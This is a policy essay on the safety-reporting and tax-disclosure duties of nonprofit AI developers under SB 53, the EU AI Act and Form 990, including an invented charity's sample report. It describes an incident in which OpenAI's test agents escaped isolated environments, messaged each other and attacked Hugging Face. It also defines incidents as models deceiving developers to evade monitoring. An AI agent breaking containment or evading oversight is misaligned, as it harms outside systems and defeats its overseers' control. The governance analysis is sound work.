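The EU AI Act's computation thresholds are much lower than the American ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ operations as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines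 on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

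The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own experiments could rely on this exclusion. Doing so would be harder for a laboratory that releases the model under a licence allowing business use, since research is then no longer the only purpose.

The EU position is clearer than the American one for nonprofits that modify existing models. The European Commission says that only those who make significant modifications take on a provider's duties, and its guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. A charity that fine-tunes a company's model for a few days would be well below that.

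The Commission published these explanations in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), two weeks before the duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could still interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

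### Four cases

The table below applies these rules to three real cases and the invented charity. It includes state duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

| Case | Duties under the state laws | Duties under the EU AI Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | None of its own; OpenAI Group has the full duties of a large developer | None of its own; the OpenAI company that provides the models has the duties | How the Foundation uses its control of the Group |
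| Ai2 | None, because its models are too small | A copyright policy and a summary of training data for its larger open models | Dangerous capabilities and risk assessments |
| University laboratory | None at present; above 10²⁶ operations, the university would probably be a large developer, unless an exemption applied | A provider's duties if it releases a general-purpose model | Models below the thresholds, and exempt research in New York |
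| Invented charity ($80 million in revenue, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations) | Basic transparency report and incident reports; no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protection for some whistleblowers in California and Illinois | Full duties for a model with systemic risk | In the states, a risk framework, summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, an independent audit |

The New York and Illinois laws do affect the Foundation in a small way, as an owner of OpenAI Group. A large developer that is privately held must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, so OpenAI Group would have to name the Foundation, which owns about 26%. The threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%, so OpenAI Group may no longer have to list the Foundation if it sells shares to the public, as it has prepared to do. The Foundation could still appoint and remove the Group's directors, but a reader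 of the state filing would not see which charity was in charge. Legislators probably chose the higher threshold because securities law already makes public companies disclose their main shareholders.

For Ai2, the gap is mostly due to the size of its models. It trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, on between five and six trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took a little over 10²⁴ operations, about 1% of the American threshold but ten times the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model. Ai2 is therefore a provider in Europe, with the lighter duties of an open-source one, and not a frontier developer in any of the three states. This seems sensible as long as computation is a good guide to danger, but less so if developers learn to get the same capabilities from much less computation.

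The invented charity has the most serious gap. Its model used 20% more computation than the threshold for a frontier model and 12 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. European regulators would expect it to assess and reduce the risks. In California it could comply by publishing the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar details, without describing any test for dangerous capabilities. The same basic rules would apply in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice. That is largely true for a company like OpenAI Group, but a charity with little revenue could comply while disclosing much less.

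By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, including whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. The invented charity is well resourced in the ordinary sense. The department could recommend counting donated computing at its market price, or adding a second threshold based on computation alone. It must also consider whether outsiders can check who is covered. They could check the value of donated computing fairly well, because a charity with audited accounts reports the value of donated services and facilities in a schedule to Form 990. But that figure may combine computing with other gifts, and the public might not see it until long after the model's release. A threshold based on computation would be simpler, though it would also impose the full duties on a university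 or small charity that had the computers but few staff to write the reports. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass any change.

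## What would a nonprofit report about capabilities and risks?

The invented charity could meet California's reporting rule in one paragraph. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish seven things when it releases a model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their published framework. Many already put this in a system card, a longer document about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, which SB 53 allows.

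European rules require more reporting, but less of it is public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can choose whether to sign. Those who sign can expect less paperwork than those who prove their compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If signatories' models pose systemic risk, they must send a Safety and Security Model Report before release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that they must also update the report as the risks change. The Code requires them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

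A report designed for charities could be as public as California's and as detailed as Europe's, with a confidential section for information too dangerous to publish.

### Training scale and intended uses

SB 53 applies to a model based on how much computation was used to train it, but the transparency report doesn't have to state that amount. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold for systemic risk. The provider must also record the amount of training computation in documents that the AI Office can request.

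The invented charity could report that its model has one trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who downloaded the model could count the parameters, but they would have to trust the charity's token count.

Both sets of rules already cover intended uses. A charity-specific rule would also require the charity to explain how those uses serve its purpose. For example, a charity devoted to scientific research would have to explain why it was releasing a general-purpose chatbot rather than a model for reading scientific papers. If the model were downloadable, the charity could say less about its actual uses than its intended ones, because developers can count downloads but can't see what people do afterwards.

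### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers test for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks that stand in for the real danger. For cyber attacks, they can have the model try to break into a practice network. For biological weapons, they can compare the plans people write with and without its help. For autonomous research, they give it programming problems that take an expert hours or days. They test for this because a model that can improve AI systems on its own might become dangerous faster than people can test it.

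Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which is everything the testers do to bring out the model's best performance. They can give it better tools, more time and more attempts, or train it further so that it stops refusing. A model that refuses every question about weapons will score zero on a simple test, and the score will mean little if a user can remove the refusals in an afternoon.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the AI company Anthropic described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections and released the model with them. The groups were small, so the true ratio could be quite different,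 but readers can see what Anthropic measured and under what conditions.

SB 53 requires less detail than the EU Code and doesn't mention elicitation. Under SB 53, a large developer's summary is due by the day it releases the model. Signatories to the EU Code must tell the AI Office how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Their full report is due by the day they put the model on the market, but in some circumstances they can deliver it up to 15 business days later if they send an interim version.

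A charity-specific rule could also require the charity to list the tests it did not run and explain why. A charity with $80 million a year might reasonably skip a trial with human volunteers, which takes money and specialist staff. Readers should know that it did, because otherwise they may take a missing result for a reassuring one. A charity that plans to publish its model for download should also have to test a version with its refusals removed, since users will make one.

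### The threshold for stronger safeguards

A test result means little until the developer has said what score it would consider dangerous. Under SB 53, the thresholds in a large developer's framework concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The EU Code covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation, such as using deception to influence large numbers of people.

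A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which may discourage it from promising much. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, compared OpenAI's two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches "critical" capabilities, and it covers models used only inside the company. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, omits that commitment and applies largely to models released outside the company. In it, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input on its tests.

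*Not For Private Gain* considers the second framework a watered-down version of the first and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever the second framework omits. A more charitable explanation is that lawyers wrote it and included only what they were sure the company could do. Either way, someone who reads only the Preparedness Framework could think OpenAI is legally obliged to stop at a point where it probably isn't.

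For each threshold, a charity's report should also state which safeguards apply once a model reaches it and whether the charity has bound itself to apply them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for critical models, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated its newest model, Astra, as critical for cyber attacks without having updated the framework. If a charity intends to publish a model for download, few safeguards will still work once it is released, so the threshold mostly has to determine whether the charity publishes the model at all.

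### The risk assessment and the board's decision

The risk assessment draws on these tests and thresholds, and it should also include how confident the developer is in its judgement. Under SB 53, the published summary doesn't have to name the person who approved it. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to explain to the AI Office why they find the remaining risk acceptable, what conditions would make it unacceptable, and how they decided to go ahead.

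A charity's officer signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, but no one has to sign a risk assessment that way. A charity-specific rule could require a named officer to certify that the assessment is complete and require the board to record its vote.

The board would also explain how it judged the risk against the charitable mission, which neither SB 53 nor the Code requires. Unlike a company's directors, a charity's directors can consider the revenue from a release only as a means of serving the charity's purpose, so needing the money isn't a complete justification. The hard question for the invented charity is why it should publish the model for download instead of running it on its own servers, where it could block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if necessary. A downloadable model is more useful to researchers because they can study its parameters directly, but the board would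 have to explain why that benefit is worth giving up control, and which researchers would benefit.

Directors may speak less freely if they expect their doubts to be made public. The public report could give only the vote and the main reasons on each side, and the confidential one could include the full discussion. Some boards would still write only that a release "advances our mission", but a board that has to describe the alternatives it rejected would find that harder.

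### Use before release

Employees often use a new model for weeks or months before the public does. The model may write code, run experiments or test other models, sometimes with more access to computers than any customer would have. SB 53 requires a large developer, but not the invented charity, to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and even within the office only people with a specific need to know may see them.

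Because transparency reports are due only on deployment, a developer that never released a model would never have to publish one. This could matter for a charity that builds a powerful model for its own scientists. A charity-specific rule could require a short public notice within, say, 30 days of the first regular internal use. The notice would state the model's approximate scale, the tasks it performs, and whether it can reach the internet or change the charity's own software. Details of the model's access belong in a confidential report, because they would help someone trying to break in.

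### Safety incidents

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In Europe the deadline depends on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines compare as follows:

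| Event | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it is part of a catastrophe or meets another part of the definition | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, on the same condition | 5 days |
| Death | 15 days, if it resulted from loss of control, tampering with or theft of the model, or a catastrophe | 10 days |
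| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days, on similar conditions | 15 days |

On 4 November 2025, the Commission also published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form's fields follow the Code's list of required information.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its parameters that causes death or injury. Without actual harm, an event counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

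An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code, according to Not For Private Gain. There had been warnings since May, when agents began exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

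The attack was serious, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. That depends partly on whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit this behavior". The public can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because the California Public Records Act doesn't apply to these reports. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better. How the European duties apply to models not yet on the market is not entirely clear, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle.

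A charity-specific rule could therefore include near misses, as the British Charity Commission's guidance already does in part. A charity would report any model that left its test environment, gained unauthorised access or ran without the required monitoring, even if no one was hurt. By that standard, what OpenAI's agents did in May, two months before the attack, would have been reportable. The rule would produce many reports, because agents often break minor rules. The charity could keep a log of small events, publish the yearly total, and send a prompt report only when an agent reaches a system outside the organisation or staff lose control of it. SB 53 already encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, so Ai2 could do this today.

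### What developers publish now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of what companies publish, and the third edition of a study begun in 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or publish more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

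The final average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46 (one passage of the paper has 43) and OpenAI 35. The fall overstates how much companies changed, because 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. But companies also seemed less willing to take part, as 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

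The individual results are more useful than the overall score for judging risk reporting, since only five indicators cover risks, while 12 cover data acquisition. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests because these tests help sell the product, whereas admitting a risk could help someone sue them.

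A charity has less to sell than a company, but it can still be sued and still needs donors. The Index excludes nonprofits on the ground that their practices naturally differ from companies', so it can't show whether charities report risks more openly. Adding a separate group for nonprofits would require little change to the method, since nearly all the indicators would apply to Ai2.

### Openness and risk assessment

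Ai2 publishes much more about how it builds its models than Anthropic or OpenAI do. It released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 along with the parameters, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, a website that rates the openness of AI models, describes the accompanying paper as impressively detailed about the data, training process, architecture and evaluation.

Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4 were almost the reverse. It did not release the model's parameters, and it earned no points in the Index for computation or the properties of its training data. But it did better than most on risk, publishing the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, naming outside evaluators and reporting how well its safeguards worked. Ai2's disclosures are far more useful for rebuilding a model, but Anthropic's are more useful for finding out whether a model could help make a biological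 weapon.

Ai2's model cards for the Olmo series have covered risks only with a brief general warning that users can easily prompt the models to produce harmful content. Ai2 also reports safety tests in its papers, mostly of whether a model refuses harmful requests. These tests are useful, but they don't measure how much a model could help an attacker who had removed the refusals. Omitting that measurement is reasonable for models as small as Ai2's, because stronger models are available to anyone who wants help with an attack.

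Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, not from a developer's assurances. This is a good argument against the large laboratories. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's risk tests on their own, but they can repeat much of Ai2's work. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins have used Olmo's parameters and training data in their own studies.

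The argument is weaker as a reason to skip a risk assessment, which makes the developer examine the model before release. Researchers examine it afterwards, when it may be too late to withdraw it, and only if they have the time and interest. None of them has to test its most dangerous abilities.

The Index supports this distinction. The five companies with downloadable models scored higher on average than the eight without, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs did very well, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Alibaba earned 75% of the points for basic information about its model and none for risks or safeguards. Some legislators nevertheless treat openness as a substitute for disclosure. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that a federal bill on model transparency would exempt "fully open-source" models.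 The exemption makes sense for information about training data, which such a developer has already published, but much less for the bill's proposed disclosures about biological weapons, where a downloadable model needs the most careful explanation.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends deciding who a disclosure is for, and what decisions it would inform, before deciding what to publish. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in the approach. It is still a sensible way to divide a charity's report. A donor deciding whether to give again needs to know whether the model crossed a threshold and how the board responded. An attorney general investigating that board needs its minutes and the full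 test results. A hospital choosing a model needs to be told the model's known weaknesses, but not how to exploit them.

A charity has good reason to keep three kinds of information confidential. The first is dangerous test material, such as a model's detailed answer to a question about growing a virus. The second is descriptions of unpatched weaknesses, which help attackers until someone fixes the problem. The charity can usually publish these after the fix. The third is trade secrets, for which a charity's reasons are weakest. A charity that gives its model away has little to protect from competitors, though it may hold a partner's secrets.

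Developers can often describe security matters in general terms without helping an attacker. In the Index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Anthropic also publishes reports on people who misuse its models. Its report for September 2026 described a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, according to Allison-Hope and Wallace. If Anthropic can publish that, a charity can probably publish the date, nature and outcome of most incidents.

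Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document without prior approval where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Critics of redaction worry that developers will use it to hide failures. A charity whose model did alarmingly well on a hacking test could redact the result on cybersecurity grounds. Defenders usually reply that readers would see that something was missing and why, that the attorney general could demand the original in an investigation, and that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is only partly convincing, because the attorney general doesn't receive the original automatically and might not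 know to request it. Large developers can also leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything, since they only have to publish summaries.

A charity-specific rule could close most of that gap. The charity would send the complete report to the attorney general, much as signatories of the EU Code send theirs to the AI Office. It would publicly name every test and say whether the model crossed the threshold, even if it had to withhold the method and the score. Disclosing that a model crossed a threshold could attract attackers, but if the charity still intends to release the model, the people at risk have a stronger claim to know.

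From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office will have difficulty giving specifics without revealing which developer was involved. A charity would do better to publish its own short account of its incidents.

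### A report for the invented charity

The table below is an example of what the invented charity might file. All the results are made up.

| Item | Public report | Confidential report to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose language model; one trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Free to download from 1 March 2027. For research and teaching, in English and Spanish; text output only. The licence forbids use in weapons or attacks, but we can't enforce this once people have downloaded the model. | Training records |
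| Cyber test | The model attacked a simulated company network 60 times and never gained full control. We had trained it not to refuse and gave it standard hacking tools and eight hours per attempt. Better tools might produce a different result. | The network's design and a record of every attempt |
| Biological test | Twenty volunteers with the model scored 31% on a written planning task; 20 without it scored 26%. This difference could be due to chance. We did no laboratory trial because we could not afford one. | The task and all the answers |
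| Autonomous research test | The model completed 14 of 40 programming tasks that take an engineer about a day. | The tasks and the model's solutions |
| Thresholds | Full control of the network in any attempt, a biological score at least twice that of the other group, or success in half of the research tasks. If the model had crossed any of these, we would not have published it for download. It crossed none. | How we chose the thresholds, and earlier drafts |
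| Risk assessment | We judge severe harm unlikely, with moderate confidence. The chief scientist signed the assessment. | The full assessment and outside reviewers' comments |
| Board decision | The board voted 7 to 2 for release, because university researchers need to study the model's parameters directly. Two directors preferred access through our own servers, since we can't recall a published model. | Minutes and directors' conflicts of interest |
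| Use before release | Staff used the model from 10 November 2026 to write and check software. It could not change its own training code. | Its access rights and our monitoring system |
| Incidents | One near miss: on 14 January 2027 a test agent reached the internet through a wrongly configured server. Staff stopped it after three hours. We found no harm to outside systems. | The server's weakness and the agent's full activity log |

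California would currently require the charity to publish only part of the first row. The charity would not have to report the near miss to anyone, since the agent caused no injury and did not deceive the staff.

The cyber test gives the most cause for concern. The model failed all 60 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 5% would do the same about once in 20 times (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So the test can't rule out a success rate of nearly 5% with the usual 95% confidence. An attacker who can download the model can also try more than once. At a 5% success rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The true rate may be much lower, and real networks have defenders, which the simulation may have lacked. The charity could narrow the range by running several hundred more attempts, which would cost little compared with training the model.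 The two directors who voted against release would have had good reason to ask for those attempts before the model was released.

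## What would it report about its for-profit partners?

The fictional charity's example report covers its tests, thresholds and board vote but leaves out the cloud company that gave it about $170 million worth of computing. Readers would want to know about that company before relying on the rest of the report, because a charity may find it hard to hold back a model that its largest supporter is waiting for, even if nobody at the company mentions the model.

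### How partners can influence a charity

Ownership can give a charity a financial interest in its own safety decisions, as it does at the OpenAI Foundation. A 10% fall in the price of its OpenAI Group shares would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed. The effect is probably small for most decisions. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and delaying a model by a few months would rarely decide whether the Foundation gets the shares. A delay would matter more near the deadline if the price were just short of the target.

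A charity should report who can appoint, remove and veto directors along with the size of its stake, because the percentage alone doesn't show who is in control. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Investors other than the Foundation held 74% when OpenAI reorganised. If each share carries one vote, the holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to agree to remove a director without the Foundation's support.

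An exclusive licence can give a technical judgement financial consequences. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained exclusive rights to its models the next year. OpenAI said the licence would expire once it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so an honest statement about a model's capabilities could have ended the main investor's licence. Not For Private Gain notes that, since the reorganisation, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. This change removed the pressure on the board, but it also removed a way for OpenAI to keep AGI out of commercial use.

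A company that pays a charity for a study may ask to review it before publication, or to delay or block its release. If the charity publishes only the studies its clients liked, the collection may be misleading even if each study is accurate. Giving a developer early access to test questions causes a different problem, because the developer can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. A high score is then poor evidence of how the model handles new problems.

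### Related organisations in Schedule R

A charity lists its related organisations in Schedule R of Form 990, with their main activities and its share in each. It must also itemise its dealings with companies it controls once dealings of one type exceed $50,000 in a year, but royalties, rent and interest must be itemised at any amount. A reader would look in this schedule for payments under the services agreement between OpenAI's two entities. The reader could learn the value of a licence but not whether it was exclusive.

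Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024), a charity controls a company with shareholders only if it owns more than 50% of the shares, by voting power or value. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is too small by value. It probably meets the threshold by voting power, because tax lawyers usually measure that by the power to elect directors, but the instructions don't discuss special shares like the Foundation's. If the Foundation decided that it didn't control the Group, it could omit the Group from Schedule R and omit what the Group pays the Foundation's directors from Part VII.

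Most partners don't belong in Schedule R. Microsoft owns about 27% of the Group but controls neither the Group nor the Foundation. The invented charity would list the cloud company only if the company could appoint, remove or veto most of the charity's directors.

### Insiders in Schedule L and donors in Schedule B

Charities report dealings with insiders in Schedule L. Draft instructions that the IRS posted in January 2025 define insiders, or "interested persons", as directors, officers, key employees, founders, large donors and their families. They also include companies in which these people together own more than 35%. The charity must list loans and grants to insiders of any size, and it must generally list business dealings with them once the payments exceed $100,000 in a year. It can leave out ordinary dealings with a publicly traded company on that company's usual terms.

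The 35% threshold is high. If the invented charity paid $5 million to a supplier in which a director owned 36%, it would have to list the payment. If the director owned 34%, and no other insider held a share, it wouldn't, although the director would gain almost as much. Schedule L also covers only the charity's own dealings, not those of a company it controls.

The charity would list its donors in Schedule B. The IRS gets their names, but the public copy usually has only the amounts, and the Constitution limits how far states can demand the names. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), charities with broad public support have to list only donors who gave more than $5,000 or 2% of total contributions, whichever is greater. For the invented charity, 2% is $1.6 million, so a chip maker could give it $1.5 million without appearing even in the IRS's copy. Fees for services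 don't count as contributions, so a company that commissions research doesn't appear in Schedule B either.

### Why donated computing stays out of revenue

In its instructions for Form 990, the IRS tells charities not to report donated services, discounts on services or the donated use of equipment as contributions. The instructions don't mention computing, but free time on a company's machines seems to fall under this rule, as does free access to models, which developers sometimes give to testers such as METR. A charity can still describe these gifts in Part III.

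The IRS gives the example of a hotel that donates room certificates to a disaster relief charity. The charity does not report them as a contribution, but if somebody else buys the certificates from the hotel and donates them, the charity reports their market value. Cloud credits resemble these certificates. By this reasoning, Ai2 would leave Google's $1.8 million in credits out of its contributions, but would report the same credits if a foundation had bought them from Google.

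Gifts of property count as contributions, as the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* explains. The invented charity's training run needed about 83 million chip-hours, or roughly 35,000 chips for 100 days. If the cloud company lent the chips, the charity would report no contribution. If it gave them outright, at $25,000 each, the charity would report about $875 million. Part of this difference is justified, because the charity could use donated chips for years afterwards. But the loan was still worth more than twice the charity's reported revenue.

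Because the free computing isn't a reportable contribution under this exclusion, it doesn't make the cloud company a large donor for Schedule B. The company therefore isn't an interested person on that ground, and the charity needn't list its purchases from the company in Schedule L. The charity would name the company only for some other reason, such as the company being one of its five highest-paid contractors. Otherwise, readers would see at most a total for donated services and facilities in Schedule D, the supplement on financial statements.

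### The rule on joint ventures

A charity can go into business with a company, but it may lose its tax exemption if the company effectively runs the business for profit. The main guidance is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), a ruling about two hypothetical charities that each put their whole hospital into a new company owned jointly with a for-profit business.

The IRS approved the venture in which the charity chose most of the board, the founding documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an unrelated firm managed the hospital. In the venture it rejected, the partners had equal numbers of directors and an affiliate of the for-profit partner was the manager. That venture also had no express duty to benefit the community, according to FindLaw's *IRS Issues Ruling Setting Standards for Hospital Joint Ventures*. The charity had agreed to a chief executive and a finance chief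 who had both worked with the for-profit partner, according to Reed Smith (1998), a law firm. Reed Smith concluded from the ruling that the charity must receive a stake worth what it put in and have enough control to keep the venture serving the charity's purpose.

The IRS is more flexible when a venture is a small part of a charity's work. In a 2004 ruling, it let a university share control of a teacher-training business equally with a company, because the university alone decided what the courses covered. If the invented charity and the cloud company sold access to a model together, the charity could probably leave billing and marketing to the company, but it would be much safer keeping decisions about release and safeguards for itself.

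The 1998 ruling now constrains OpenAI less directly. It concerns ventures that the tax code treats as partnerships, whose activities count as the charity's own. OpenAI Group is a corporation, and tax law usually treats a corporation's activities as separate from its shareholders'. The ruling also does not require any charity to publish its agreement with a partner. A charity must state on Form 990 whether it took part in a joint venture and whether it had a written policy for evaluating one.

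### What a trial revealed about OpenAI

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* says Christiano's appointment met the minimum that OpenAI had agreed with California but left the board "overwhelmingly conflicted".

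Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs the board and runs Sierra, an AI company that *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY respectively. Not For Private Gain observes that both companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer's chief executive may want early access or low prices, but has less to gain from any one decision than someone with a large stake in a supplier.

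Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has stakes in companies that have done business with OpenAI. In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyer showed the court in *Musk v. Altman* a list of his holdings in nine of them. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion power company with no revenue. Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI.

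Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made an agreement in 2024, and that he didn't sign it. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. Recusal kept him out of the final decision, but he had already helped bring Helion to the board's attention, so a charity's report should name the person who proposed a deal as well as those who approved it. This doesn't prove that the deal was bad for OpenAI, and the court never decided whether it was.

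The size of each holding also matters, because a list of names alone would make Altman's conflict over the chip maker Cerebras look as serious as his conflict over Helion. His Cerebras stake was worth $3.2 million, less than 1/500 of his stake in Helion. OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion according to Reuters and $20 billion according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also disclosed stakes in Cerebras and Helion at the trial, The American Bazaar reported.

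The Foundation probably wouldn't have to list the Helion deal in Schedule L. At Helion's valuation of $5.4 billion, Altman's stake was worth about 31% of the company. The IRS's 35% test for corporations counts the combined votes of all insiders, and votes may be distributed differently from value. Brockman is an insider because he is a founder of OpenAI. If votes matched value, he and other insiders would need to own only about $190 million of Helion for their combined share with Altman to pass 35%. Even then, the deal wouldn't go in Schedule L as long as Helion dealt with the Group and not the Foundation.

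Such deals can affect how many independent directors a charity reports on Form 990. A director can lose independent status over a dealing with a related organisation if the charity would have had to report that dealing on Schedule L had it been the one involved. But readers see only the number of independent directors, not which dealings the charity considered.

Securities law would require more disclosure if OpenAI Group sold shares to the public. A public company must disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest, and say how large the interest is. OpenAI Group would almost certainly have to disclose such deals with Helion. Altman's stake alone probably wouldn't require it to disclose deals with Cerebras, because the rules generally disregard insiders' stakes in the other company if they add up to less than 10%. A rule for charities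 could copy this test and apply it to every company the charity controls.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

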